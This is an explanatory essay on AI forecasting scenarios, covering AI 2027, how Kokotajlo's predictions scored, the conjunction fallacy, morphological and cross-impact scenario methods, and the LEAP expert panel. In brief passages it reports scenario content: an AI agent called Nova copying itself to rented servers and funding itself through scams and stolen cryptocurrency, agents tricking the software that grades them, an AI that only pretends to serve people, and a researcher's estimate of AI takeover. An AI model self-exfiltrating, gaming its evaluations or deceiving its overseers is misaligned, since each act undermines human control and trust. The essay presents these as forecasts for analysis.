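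He explained his reasoning in an interview with the magazine editor Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He started with existing technology and asked what people would obviously do with it next. Models that predict text could learn to write it, which would lead to chatbots. Chatbots could then write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and later several of them could divide up a task and check each other's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and people now call them agents.

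OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the following year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He left in 2024 after a public dispute and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published a much longer scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. OpenBrain's Agent-1 makes algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. China unites its AI researchers in a single national effort and plans to steal OpenBrain's models. By the end of 2027, AI is better than every human at every task.

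AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The scenario was based on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people, rather than on random draws. In a tabletop exercise, players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do.

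Replacing draws with best guesses makes a scenario easier to defend, because its writers can give a reason for everything in it, but it removes nearly all the surprises. Suppose ten unrelated shocks each have a 10% chance of happening in any given year. The best guess for each is that it won't happen, so a writer who always follows the best guess will describe a year without shocks. Yet about 65% of years would have at least one, and the chance of five years in a row without any is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it gave the 70% answer all 200 times.

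Tabletop exercises can bring back some surprises, since players do things the writers wouldn't have thought of. But the exercises for *AI 2027* were about AI, so they probably didn't help much with pandemics or financial crises.

Writing a second draft also weakens the rule against working backwards, because the writers have already seen one ending. They had no particular ending in mind the first time. But they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome too, so they added a branch that they knew from the start would end with the world slowing down.

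In July 2026 the AI Futures Project used the same technique to make a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a course the world could take, which its subtitle calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". Unlike a forecast, a plan isn't necessarily worse for being improbable. If it has a 5% chance of being adopted, people may still want to raise that chance, and the story is useful if it helps them see whether the steps would work.

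### How the scenarios have scored

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario made for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of Kokotajlo's predictions were correct, which is impressive for a scenario written more than a year before ChatGPT. The share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. He was close on AI companies' revenue in 2023, which he expected to be high enough to recover the cost of training within about a year, and on the amount of computation in the largest training run of 2024. One of his worst misses was a prediction that many new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024. Seven new factories opened from 2022 to 2024, but none could make the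 most advanced chips.

The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on one person's intuition. Lifland, who commented on the scores, was about to publish a scenario with Kokotajlo. The 35 predictions also weren't independent. If larger models had stopped improving in 2022, most of the predictions about revenue, hype, training runs and chatbots would have failed. The results are good evidence that Kokotajlo understood this trend very well, but weaker evidence that he can predict what comes after it.

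Kokotajlo found it harder to predict events outside AI laboratories. In the interview with Collier, he agreed that he had basically been wrong about propaganda. He had expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026. He thought American limits on chip exports to China would come in 2024, two years later than they did. He was right that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, but he had expected developers to build assistants by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead.

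The newer scenario has more numbers, which makes it easier to score. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

The predictions behind the 65% varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at two months or less. The 65% also depends on how the predictions are combined. A simple average of the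 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories.

They then applied the 65% pace to the rest of the scenario, which has AI taking off during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At that pace, the takeoff would come 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they put the takeoff later still, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

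This calculation assumes that a scenario that is too fast one year will be too fast to the same degree the next. Nine months later, that assumption no longer looked right. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

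The new figure covers only one measure at one company, so it doesn't mean the whole scenario is five months late. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But this measure matters most to the scenario, because everything in 2027 follows from AI speeding up AI research. It was also one of the measures behind the scenario's schedule in February.

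### The most likely year and the median year

Many people took the title *AI 2027* to mean that its writers expected AGI in 2027. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the writers' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten reported, and Lifland's was 2031.

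The two dates differ because AGI can't arrive much sooner than the most likely year but could arrive much later. These invented probabilities illustrate this for someone forecasting in early 2025.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 13% | 17% |
| 2027 | 20% | 37% |
| 2028 | 14% | 51% |
| 2029 | 10% | 61% |
| 2030 | 7% | 68% |
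| Later or never | 32% | |

This forecaster gives no year a higher probability than 2027, but gives a 63% chance that AGI will arrive later. The median is 2028. The average date would be later still, and would be undefined if there were some chance that AGI never arrives.

A story has to put AGI in a particular year, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. But someone who plans only for that year ignores the other 80% of the forecaster's probability. Putting the median next to the title from the beginning would have been clearer.

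Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. The table below covers different milestones, so its dates don't track a single forecast. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

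| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median of 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The April 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the November update, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters at the top of that range therefore have a median before 2028 for this second milestone, which is close to advanced AI, and those at the bottom have a later one.

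### Simulated trajectories

These forecasts rely partly on a computer simulation presented in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Each run assigns a value to every uncertain quantity, such as how good AI is at choosing research projects, and calculates how progress would unfold. As AI improves, it speeds up the research that improves it further, so later years in each trajectory depend on earlier ones. This is also true of Kokotajlo's method, but the simulation can produce thousands of trajectories.

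The model first used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate when coding would be automated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They preferred the second, which subtracts one from the speedup, finds how long the result takes to double, and continues the trend. If programmers now work twice as fast, three doublings would make them nine times as fast.

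METR's estimate was unlikely under the model. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive, the probability that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's assumptions but discarded the trajectories that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining trajectories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because progress then hadn't been accelerating as sharply.

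Discarding trajectories in this way makes the uncertain quantities depend on one another, even if they were initially independent. Suppose AI's coding ability and research judgment are each either high or low, with all four combinations equally likely, and a large speedup happens if at least one is high. Observing the speedup rules out "both low" and leaves each of the other three combinations with a probability of one third. Each ability now has a two-thirds chance of being high, and multiplying these gives 44% for both being high. The correct figure is 33%, because high coding ability is enough to explain the speedup, which makes high research judgment less likely.

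Keeping whole trajectories preserves this correlation automatically. The purpose of this exercise is to change the probabilities. A reader who discards silly futures from Kokotajlo's button also changes them, but without new evidence.

The February 2027 date still deserves caution. If a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, the trajectories that match it come from the edge of what the model's makers thought possible, where they had the least reason to trust the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be.

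Karthik Tadepalli had written an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he points out that evidence of faster AI research is not evidence that automated researchers will quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. That might require data from fields outside AI, which could take a long time to collect.

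His objection concerns a conditional probability. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2028 and a 50% chance to AI that beats experts at virtually everything by then. If the second requires the first, they must think that, if the first arrives before 2028, there is a two-thirds chance that the second does too. METR's report is a good reason to raise the 75%, but Tadepalli is right that it provides very little evidence about the two thirds. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions. Many people were sceptical, while the safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months.

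### Why a more detailed story is less probable

The main objection to all these scenarios is that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true, because each detail could be wrong. This table shows the chance that a whole story is true if each detail has the same probability of being true, given that the earlier ones are.

| Number of details | 95% each | 90% each | 80% each |
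|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.001% |

*AI 2027* contains far more than 50 details, so some of it is almost certainly wrong. Its writers know this and describe it as one of many possible futures.

Readers, however, often judge a story by how well it fits together. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

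Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The estimate should have been lower with a cause added, but it was more than three times as high.

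Scenario writers often add causes for the events they describe. In Kokotajlo's 2020 trajectory, a movement to restrict AI seems more believable because millions of drivers have lost their jobs. But a future with both the job losses and the movement is less likely than one with the movement, whatever its cause.

Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that each layer of speculation makes it less probable. But he sees scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasting, and says that two people who argue about a "fast takeoff" may mean different things by it, which they can find out by comparing stories. Writing a scenario also raises questions that nobody had asked. For example, he only started to wonder how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings when he reached that part of his 2021 scenario. *AI 2027*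 adds that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, and compares the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan.

These are good reasons, and the scores support the last one. A scenario can be useful without being entirely true. If it has 50 details, each with a 90% chance of being right, it will almost certainly contain a mistake, but on average 45 of the details will be right.

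Another of Kokotajlo's reasons is harder to accept. He says that people who write out a possibility they had dismissed may find that every step makes sense, and so come to think it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman's analysts probably had the same experience with Poland, because the steps of a good story seem to make sense whether or not the story is probable.

But the analysts' estimates can also support Kokotajlo. The suspension has to be at least as likely as the invasion and suspension together. The 0.47% may have been too high because the story was persuasive. But the 0.14% may instead have been too low because the first group hadn't thought of an invasion, in which case the second group learned something from the story. The superpowers didn't suspend relations in 1983, but both probabilities were so small that this doesn't show which estimate was better.

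A writer who gives a detailed story its own probability can learn from it without being misled by how vivid it is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will take over a government by 2035, then writes a story of how it happens and gives that story a 2% chance. The story can't be more likely than the takeover it describes, so they have to raise the first number or lower the second. If they give the story only 0.01%, they have no reason to change the original 1%, however vivid the story is.

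Counting cases can help people avoid judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher percentage for the combination. When the question was how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made that error. Readers of a scenario can likewise imagine 100 futures, estimate in how many AI automates its own research by 2028, and then estimate in how many of those China also steals the leading model.

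## Five AI scenarios built without probabilities

People who don't trust their probabilities can still write scenarios without them. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, tell five stories about how advanced AI could develop. They give each story two endings and don't estimate how likely any of them is.

The stories go year by year, like *AI 2027*, but the centre chose them by morphological analysis rather than cross-impact balances, a stricter method explained below. In a morphological analysis, the analyst lists uncertain parameters and gives each one a few possible values, then rules out inconsistent combinations and picks a small, varied set from the rest. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky began developing the method in the 1930s. According to *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017), the parameters should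 be as independent of one another as possible, and so should the values.

### From 25 parameters to nine

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters that could change important decisions, such as where billions in AI investment should go. It kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question.

| Parameter | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps |
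| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals, even when people can't judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
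| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all the others |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China race | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI |

Most of these would be easier to judge than the entries on Kokotajlo's list. Large-scale misuse, for example, means more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or a change of more than 3% in election outcomes.

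The centre dropped parameters that it saw mainly as causes or consequences of others. The causes included a global recession, a public backlash and the loss of Taiwanese chips, and the consequences included job losses. This keeps the list short, but parameters that share a dropped cause are still correlated. The centre expected, for example, that losing Taiwan's chips would slow the growth of computing power and make an arms race more likely. The researchers also brought Taiwan back into the stories, where China invades the island in one ending and blockades it in another.

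### Ruling out combinations

Nine yes-or-no parameters make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude. This is much faster than reading all 512 combinations, because excluding one pair removes a quarter of them, or 128.

The centre ruled out some combinations of parameters, such as a US–China race without automated research. It thought AI would be unlikely to become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. It also ruled out having neither automated research nor scalable alignment, because misaligned AI is less dangerous if it is less capable.

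| | Race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, alignment solved | Kept | Kept |
| Automated research, alignment unsolved | Kept | Kept |
| No automated research, alignment solved | Ruled out | Kept |
| No automated research, alignment unsolved | Ruled out by both rules | Ruled out |

Each rule removes two of the eight combinations. They overlap in one, so five remain.

The grid also shows a mistake. The only combination left without automated research is one in which somebody has solved alignment, which is a strange choice. One of the centre's five scenarios, Plateau, has no automated research, and its AI agents keep learning to trick the software that grades them, so the rule, taken literally, would have deleted it. The researchers probably meant that solved and unsolved alignment don't need separate stories when there is no automated research. In that case they should have merged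 the two combinations.

The centre's other two rules have similar mistakes. One excludes a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead, unless there is a safety agreement. This fits the table's definitions, because an American front-runner would also be at least a year ahead of China. But the rule's explanation describes the narrow lead as at least a year, which would be compatible with an American front-runner. The other rule was meant to exclude powerful open models without large-scale misuse, but the centre's notation excludes open models without adequate guardrails, which is nearly the opposite. A computer following the written rules would have produced the wrong list.

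By my count of the combinations, though, the number would have been the same.

The four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations under either version, so the researchers had to rely on judgment for most of the narrowing to five stories.

Scoring every pair makes such judgments easier to check. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept only those rated 2 or 3, which removed eight of the 20. A language model supplied arguments, but people decided the scores. A reader who disagrees with a score can change it and see which excluded combinations return.

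### Choosing five stories

The Centre for Future Generations next grouped similar combinations. For example, 24 of the 210 have automated research, a narrow American lead and no safety agreement. The researchers wrote a separate scenario only if they thought changing another parameter, such as open models or alignment, would matter to policymakers. They wanted at most ten scenarios and ended up with five, each with two endings.

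They also consulted experts, 20 by their own count, though their appendix names 18. The experts came from universities, civil society and government, and included Kokotajlo and Lifland. The centre excluded people who worked in the AI industry. The experts saw drafts in September 2024 and discussed them in November, and some sent more comments until April 2025. Their feedback changed at least one scenario. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts suggested a long standoff, so the scenario now has both endings.

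The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out what each scenario assumes.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | More computing power brings little improvement, and investment dries up | Cheap, modest AI becomes an ordinary tool | Hackers remove an open model's safeguards, and cyberattacks spread |
| Big AI | Agents are useful but need supervision, and a few American companies dominate | Europe builds a competitive rival | American companies use the threat of leaving Europe to fight its laws |
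| Diplomacy | AI improves faster than researchers can align it, and an incident pushes governments to cooperate | Researchers solve alignment, and a treaty licenses advanced AI | Alignment lags, and the US and China start to loosen their limits |
| Arms race | The US and China treat AI as a military asset and can't check on each other | China invades Taiwan | China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce |
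| Take-off | AI takes over its own development, and speed comes before safety | Self-improving AI brings abundance | AI only pretends to serve people |

The stories are much more specific than the parameters. In Diplomacy, the incident involves an AI agent called Nova, which copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams and stolen cryptocurrency. None of the nine parameters requires anything like this. As with Kokotajlo's random draws, the writers add the causes to an outline produced by the method.

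### Combinations that support themselves

A combination can contain no contradictory pair and still be unlikely to last. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes a stricter test. Experts score how strongly each value of one parameter promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. The analyst then adds up the scores for each value in a combination. The combination is consistent if, for every parameter:

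total score of the chosen value ≥ total score of any other value

Here is an example with invented scores. A positive score means the development on the left makes the one at the top more likely, and a negative score means it makes it less likely. If the development on the left doesn't happen, its scores change sign.

| | Automated research | Race | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | – | +2 | +1 |
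| Race | +1 | – | −2 |
| Agreement | −2 | −3 | – |

The centre's rules allow a world with automated research but no race and no agreement, and no two of that world's features contradict each other. But automated research adds 2 to the score for a race and the lack of an agreement adds 3, for a total of +5. The combination fails because the scores favour a race and this world has none.

The combination of automated research, a race and no agreement is consistent. Automated research scores 1 + 2 = 3, the race scores 2 + 3 = 5, and an agreement scores 1 − 2 = −1, so each development that happens has a positive total and the one that doesn't has a negative total. Of the eight combinations, the only other consistent one is an agreement with no race and no automated research.

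Weimer-Jehle's own example has five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, and only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray share an opinion, although neither influences the other directly. The test can reveal indirect links that nobody entered in the table. The test also works for much larger problems. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of ten global systems, each with three to five possible states, and software checks every combination.

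A test this strict can reject a plausible future. The better ending of Diplomacy, which has automated research and a safety agreement but no race, fails the test above because agreements hold back research in the invented scores. In reality, companies might have strong commercial reasons to continue the research under licence. A failed test can mean that the future is unstable, that a score is wrong, or that the list leaves out something that would make the combination stable.

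*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out that both methods also ignore the order of events. This is a problem for the rule against a race without automated research. In the centre's Arms race story, both governments start large projects in 2026, after AI proves good at hacking, but AI doesn't dramatically speed up research until late 2027. The combination that the researchers ruled out therefore seems to last for about a year in their own scenario.

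### Impossible, unlikely or just left out

Ruling out a combination amounts to giving it a probability of zero. This is correct for a contradiction, such as an American company that is both more than a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But the centre also excluded combinations it found implausible, and it left out the combination of open models and no large-scale misuse, which it didn't consider unlikely, because it thought stories about misuse would be more useful to policymakers.

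Small exclusions can add up. If four rules each remove futures with a total probability of 5%, and the rules don't overlap, there's a 20% chance that the planner has no scenario for what happens. Giving a combination a low probability instead of excluding it also lets a forecaster raise the probability when new evidence appears. If the forecaster starts at 2%, then sees evidence that's ten times as likely if the combination is true as if it's false, the probability rises to about 17%, whereas a probability of zero would stay at zero.

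On the other hand, ruling out futures is quick, and nobody has to decide whether a strange one has a probability of 1% or 3%. If policymakers will read only ten scenarios, it makes little difference whether an omitted one had a probability of zero or 0.1%.

The bigger loss is that readers can't tell which of the remaining scenarios are plausible and which are remote. Suppose a planner can halve the damage from only one of two scenarios, one with a 40% chance and the other with a 2% chance. If both would do equal damage, preparing for the likelier one prevents 20 times as much expected damage. If the unlikely one would be 50 times as bad, the planner should prepare for that one instead. The planner can't tell which case applies without at least rough probabilities.

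Readers may also treat the share of scenarios in which something happens as its probability. AI greatly speeds up its own development in three of the five scenarios, which could suggest a 60% chance. If the centre had merged Diplomacy with Arms race, the same reasoning would give 50%, even though merging them would not make the speed-up any less likely.

Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates scenarios without ranking them. They started it with relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Across the resulting scenarios, five of the 15 pairs of countries go to war, including all three wars that actually broke out among those countries by January 2026. This is a good result, although the researchers knew about the wars when they designed the program. Someone given the scenarios in 2021 could not have told which three of the five wars would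 happen.

Leaving out probabilities becomes a bigger problem over time, as the Plateau scenario shows. In Plateau, progress has slowed further by late 2026 and companies struggle to fund larger training runs. By then, real AI systems had matched professional forecasters, and Anthropic had raised more than $93 billion from the public. Plateau could still come true later, but it is clearly less likely than it was in July 2025. A probability could have fallen as the evidence came in, but the scenario still takes up as much space as each of the other four.

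The Centre for Future Generations still made some judgments of likelihood, since one of its main conclusions is that scenarios without disruption are unlikely. *AI 2027* is more open about this, stating that its story is close to the course its writers considered most likely.

### The dispute over probabilities

Scenario planners have argued for decades about whether to give scenarios probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the case against probabilities to Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios about nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn wanted to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, not to predict which would happen. Pierre Wack brought scenarios to the oil company Shell, where he thought managers relied too much on financial forecasts. Former Shell planners and their colleagues then spread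 his approach through consulting firms.

Shell's experience is the best-known argument for the approach. In the early 1970s, its planners described some futures in which oil producers restricted supply and others in which growth continued. Abdelwahed and colleagues write that when the 1973 oil embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption. They benefited from this without a probability, but one success can't show that they would have done worse with one.

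Wack's followers worry that once a scenario is labelled "most likely", managers will plan for it and ignore the rest, including unlikely scenarios that could do the most harm. They also think probabilities look more precise than they are and distract from the story. In their experience, teams can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable each one is.

The last point could equally be a reason to ask for probabilities. If one member of a team puts the chance of a war at 5% and another puts it at 50%, they may both call it "plausible" and miss a disagreement that matters for the budget. Treating all scenarios as equally likely, as some of Wack's followers recommend, is itself a claim about probability, and usually a poor one. A more defensible claim would be that every scenario deserves some preparation.

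Millett argues that people don't treat scenarios equally anyway. Managers prefer the ones that interest them or match their hopes, and probabilities can force them to look at a likely scenario they dislike. Giving a number also makes people explain their assumptions, and they can revise the number when something changes. Millett had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with software from the research organisation Battelle that combined probabilities with cross-impact scores. That experience also gave him a professional stake in whether scenarios should have probabilities.

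Millett recommends probabilities when an organisation has enough time and money, a team that understands probabilities, and managers who are comfortable with numbers. These conditions are about whether people will use the probabilities well. They don't show that the probabilities will be accurate, and he offers no test of that.

### Questions tied to decisions

Sarma and colleagues suggest a compromise in which planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimizing for one estimate. They recommend looking for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and are hard to handle, especially without preparation. They argue that a war over Taiwan needs a thorough plan even if people consider it unlikely.

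This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Governments can prepare for only a small fraction of unlikely disasters, so someone still has to decide which are plausible enough to plan for.

Their better suggestion is to ask conditional questions about choices. A 20% chance of some event is of little use to an official who doesn't know whether any available policy would change it. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance of a US–China war over AI, and an official is deciding whether to fund technology for inspecting data centres. The official needs to know the chance of war with the funding and without it, which might be 12% and 22%. If there is a one-in-five chance that the official approves the funding, these average to the original 20%, but the forecast could also be 20% if the funding had no effect on the risk.

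These forecasts have to be causal, because governments may fund inspections mainly when relations are already good.

The centre's scenarios would suit such questions well, because each has two endings that share a story up to a certain point. In Arms race, China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028, and the United States refuses because it couldn't verify compliance. A month later China either invades Taiwan or blockades it. Forecasters could estimate the chance of each ending, and of neither, given the story so far, without having to say how likely the whole story was. They could then estimate how those chances would change if reliable inspections had made the pause acceptable.

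Sarma and colleagues suggest several triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but they warn against deciding in advance how to respond to any of them. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. How much a milestone matters often depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

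The centre's parameters could serve as triggers too, but a yes-or-no threshold can hide progress towards it. The centre counts AI research as automated once AI makes it three times as fast. The November 2026 estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 falls below that threshold, but it is already a good reason to spend less time preparing for Plateau.

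## Expert panels and language models as sources of probabilities

Planners who don't trust their own probabilities can ask experts, although experts often disagree. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock is now one of the researchers behind the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The panel asks a few hundred experts for numerical forecasts about once a month and records how much their answers differ.

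### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts spend about 44 minutes on each survey, receive $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy.

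Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the researchers' lists, 280 (7%) took part. Others joined on the recommendation of someone on the lists. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people first invited. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the invitees, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct for unrecorded traits. For example, laboratory employees who answer a monthly survey may expect different things from AI than those who ignore it.

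### How a topic becomes a question

The panel takes topics from research papers, forecasting platforms, public statements by AI leaders, academic advisers and the panelists themselves. The questions cover what goes into AI, what it can do, who uses it and what effects it has. Some surveys have a theme. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth was designed around AI speeding up its own development.

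Many of the questions resemble entries on Kokotajlo's list, but include the resolution criteria he left out. For investment, the panel asks forecasters for the amounts that they think the actual figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For private AI investment in 2030, the median expert gave $175 billion at the 25% level and $260 billion at the 50% level. Readers can therefore choose a threshold afterwards. For example, someone who counts anything above $175 billion as a surge gets a probability of 75%.

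Careful wording can still go wrong. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the paper at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that these are different quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, expects 90% of panelists to recognize it if it happens, and expects 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expert's best forecast of the vote is then:

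0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

The researchers corrected the text, but a superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The researchers had asked about a future vote because they could score the answers, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which description came true. titotal would also ask for the plain probability that each description comes true, even though nobody could score it. That seems right, since most readers want that probability.

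### A set of credences that nobody holds

The panel usually reports the median answer to each question, which a few extreme answers can't change much. But when experts divide 100% among several outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts give probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first answers 60%, 30% and 10%, the second 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. Murphy and colleagues use averages for such questions, because if each expert's probabilities add up to 100%, the averages do too.

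Using averages of experts' probabilities as a credence set can also hide strong disagreement. In an invented example, two experts estimate how likely it is that AI will automate its own research and that a government will take over the leading AI company. Both think a takeover will happen only if research is automated. The first gives automation 90%, and a takeover 90% if automation happens, so the overall probability of a takeover is 81%. The second gives 10% to each of these, so the overall probability of a takeover is 1%. The averages are 50% for automation and 41% for a takeover, although the first expert thinks both are very likely and the second thinks both are very unlikely.

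| | First expert | Second expert | Average of the two experts | Independent draws from 50% and 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and takeover | 81% | 1% | 41% | 20.5% |
| Automation only | 9% | 9% | 9% | 29.5% |
| Takeover only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| Neither | 10% | 90% | 50% | 29.5% |

If someone entered 50% and 41% into Kokotajlo's button, a fifth of the futures would include a takeover without automation, which both experts consider impossible.

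The easiest remedy is to keep each expert's answers together by picking an expert at random and then drawing a future from that expert's credences. Murphy and colleagues do the equivalent for single questions when they pool the experts' ranges to measure total uncertainty. They find that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A forecaster who combined the answers one question at a time and then treated the results as independent would lose much of this structure. Keeping the answers together still doesn't show how each expert thinks the developments depend on one another, so researchers have to ask about that separately.

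### What the panel expects

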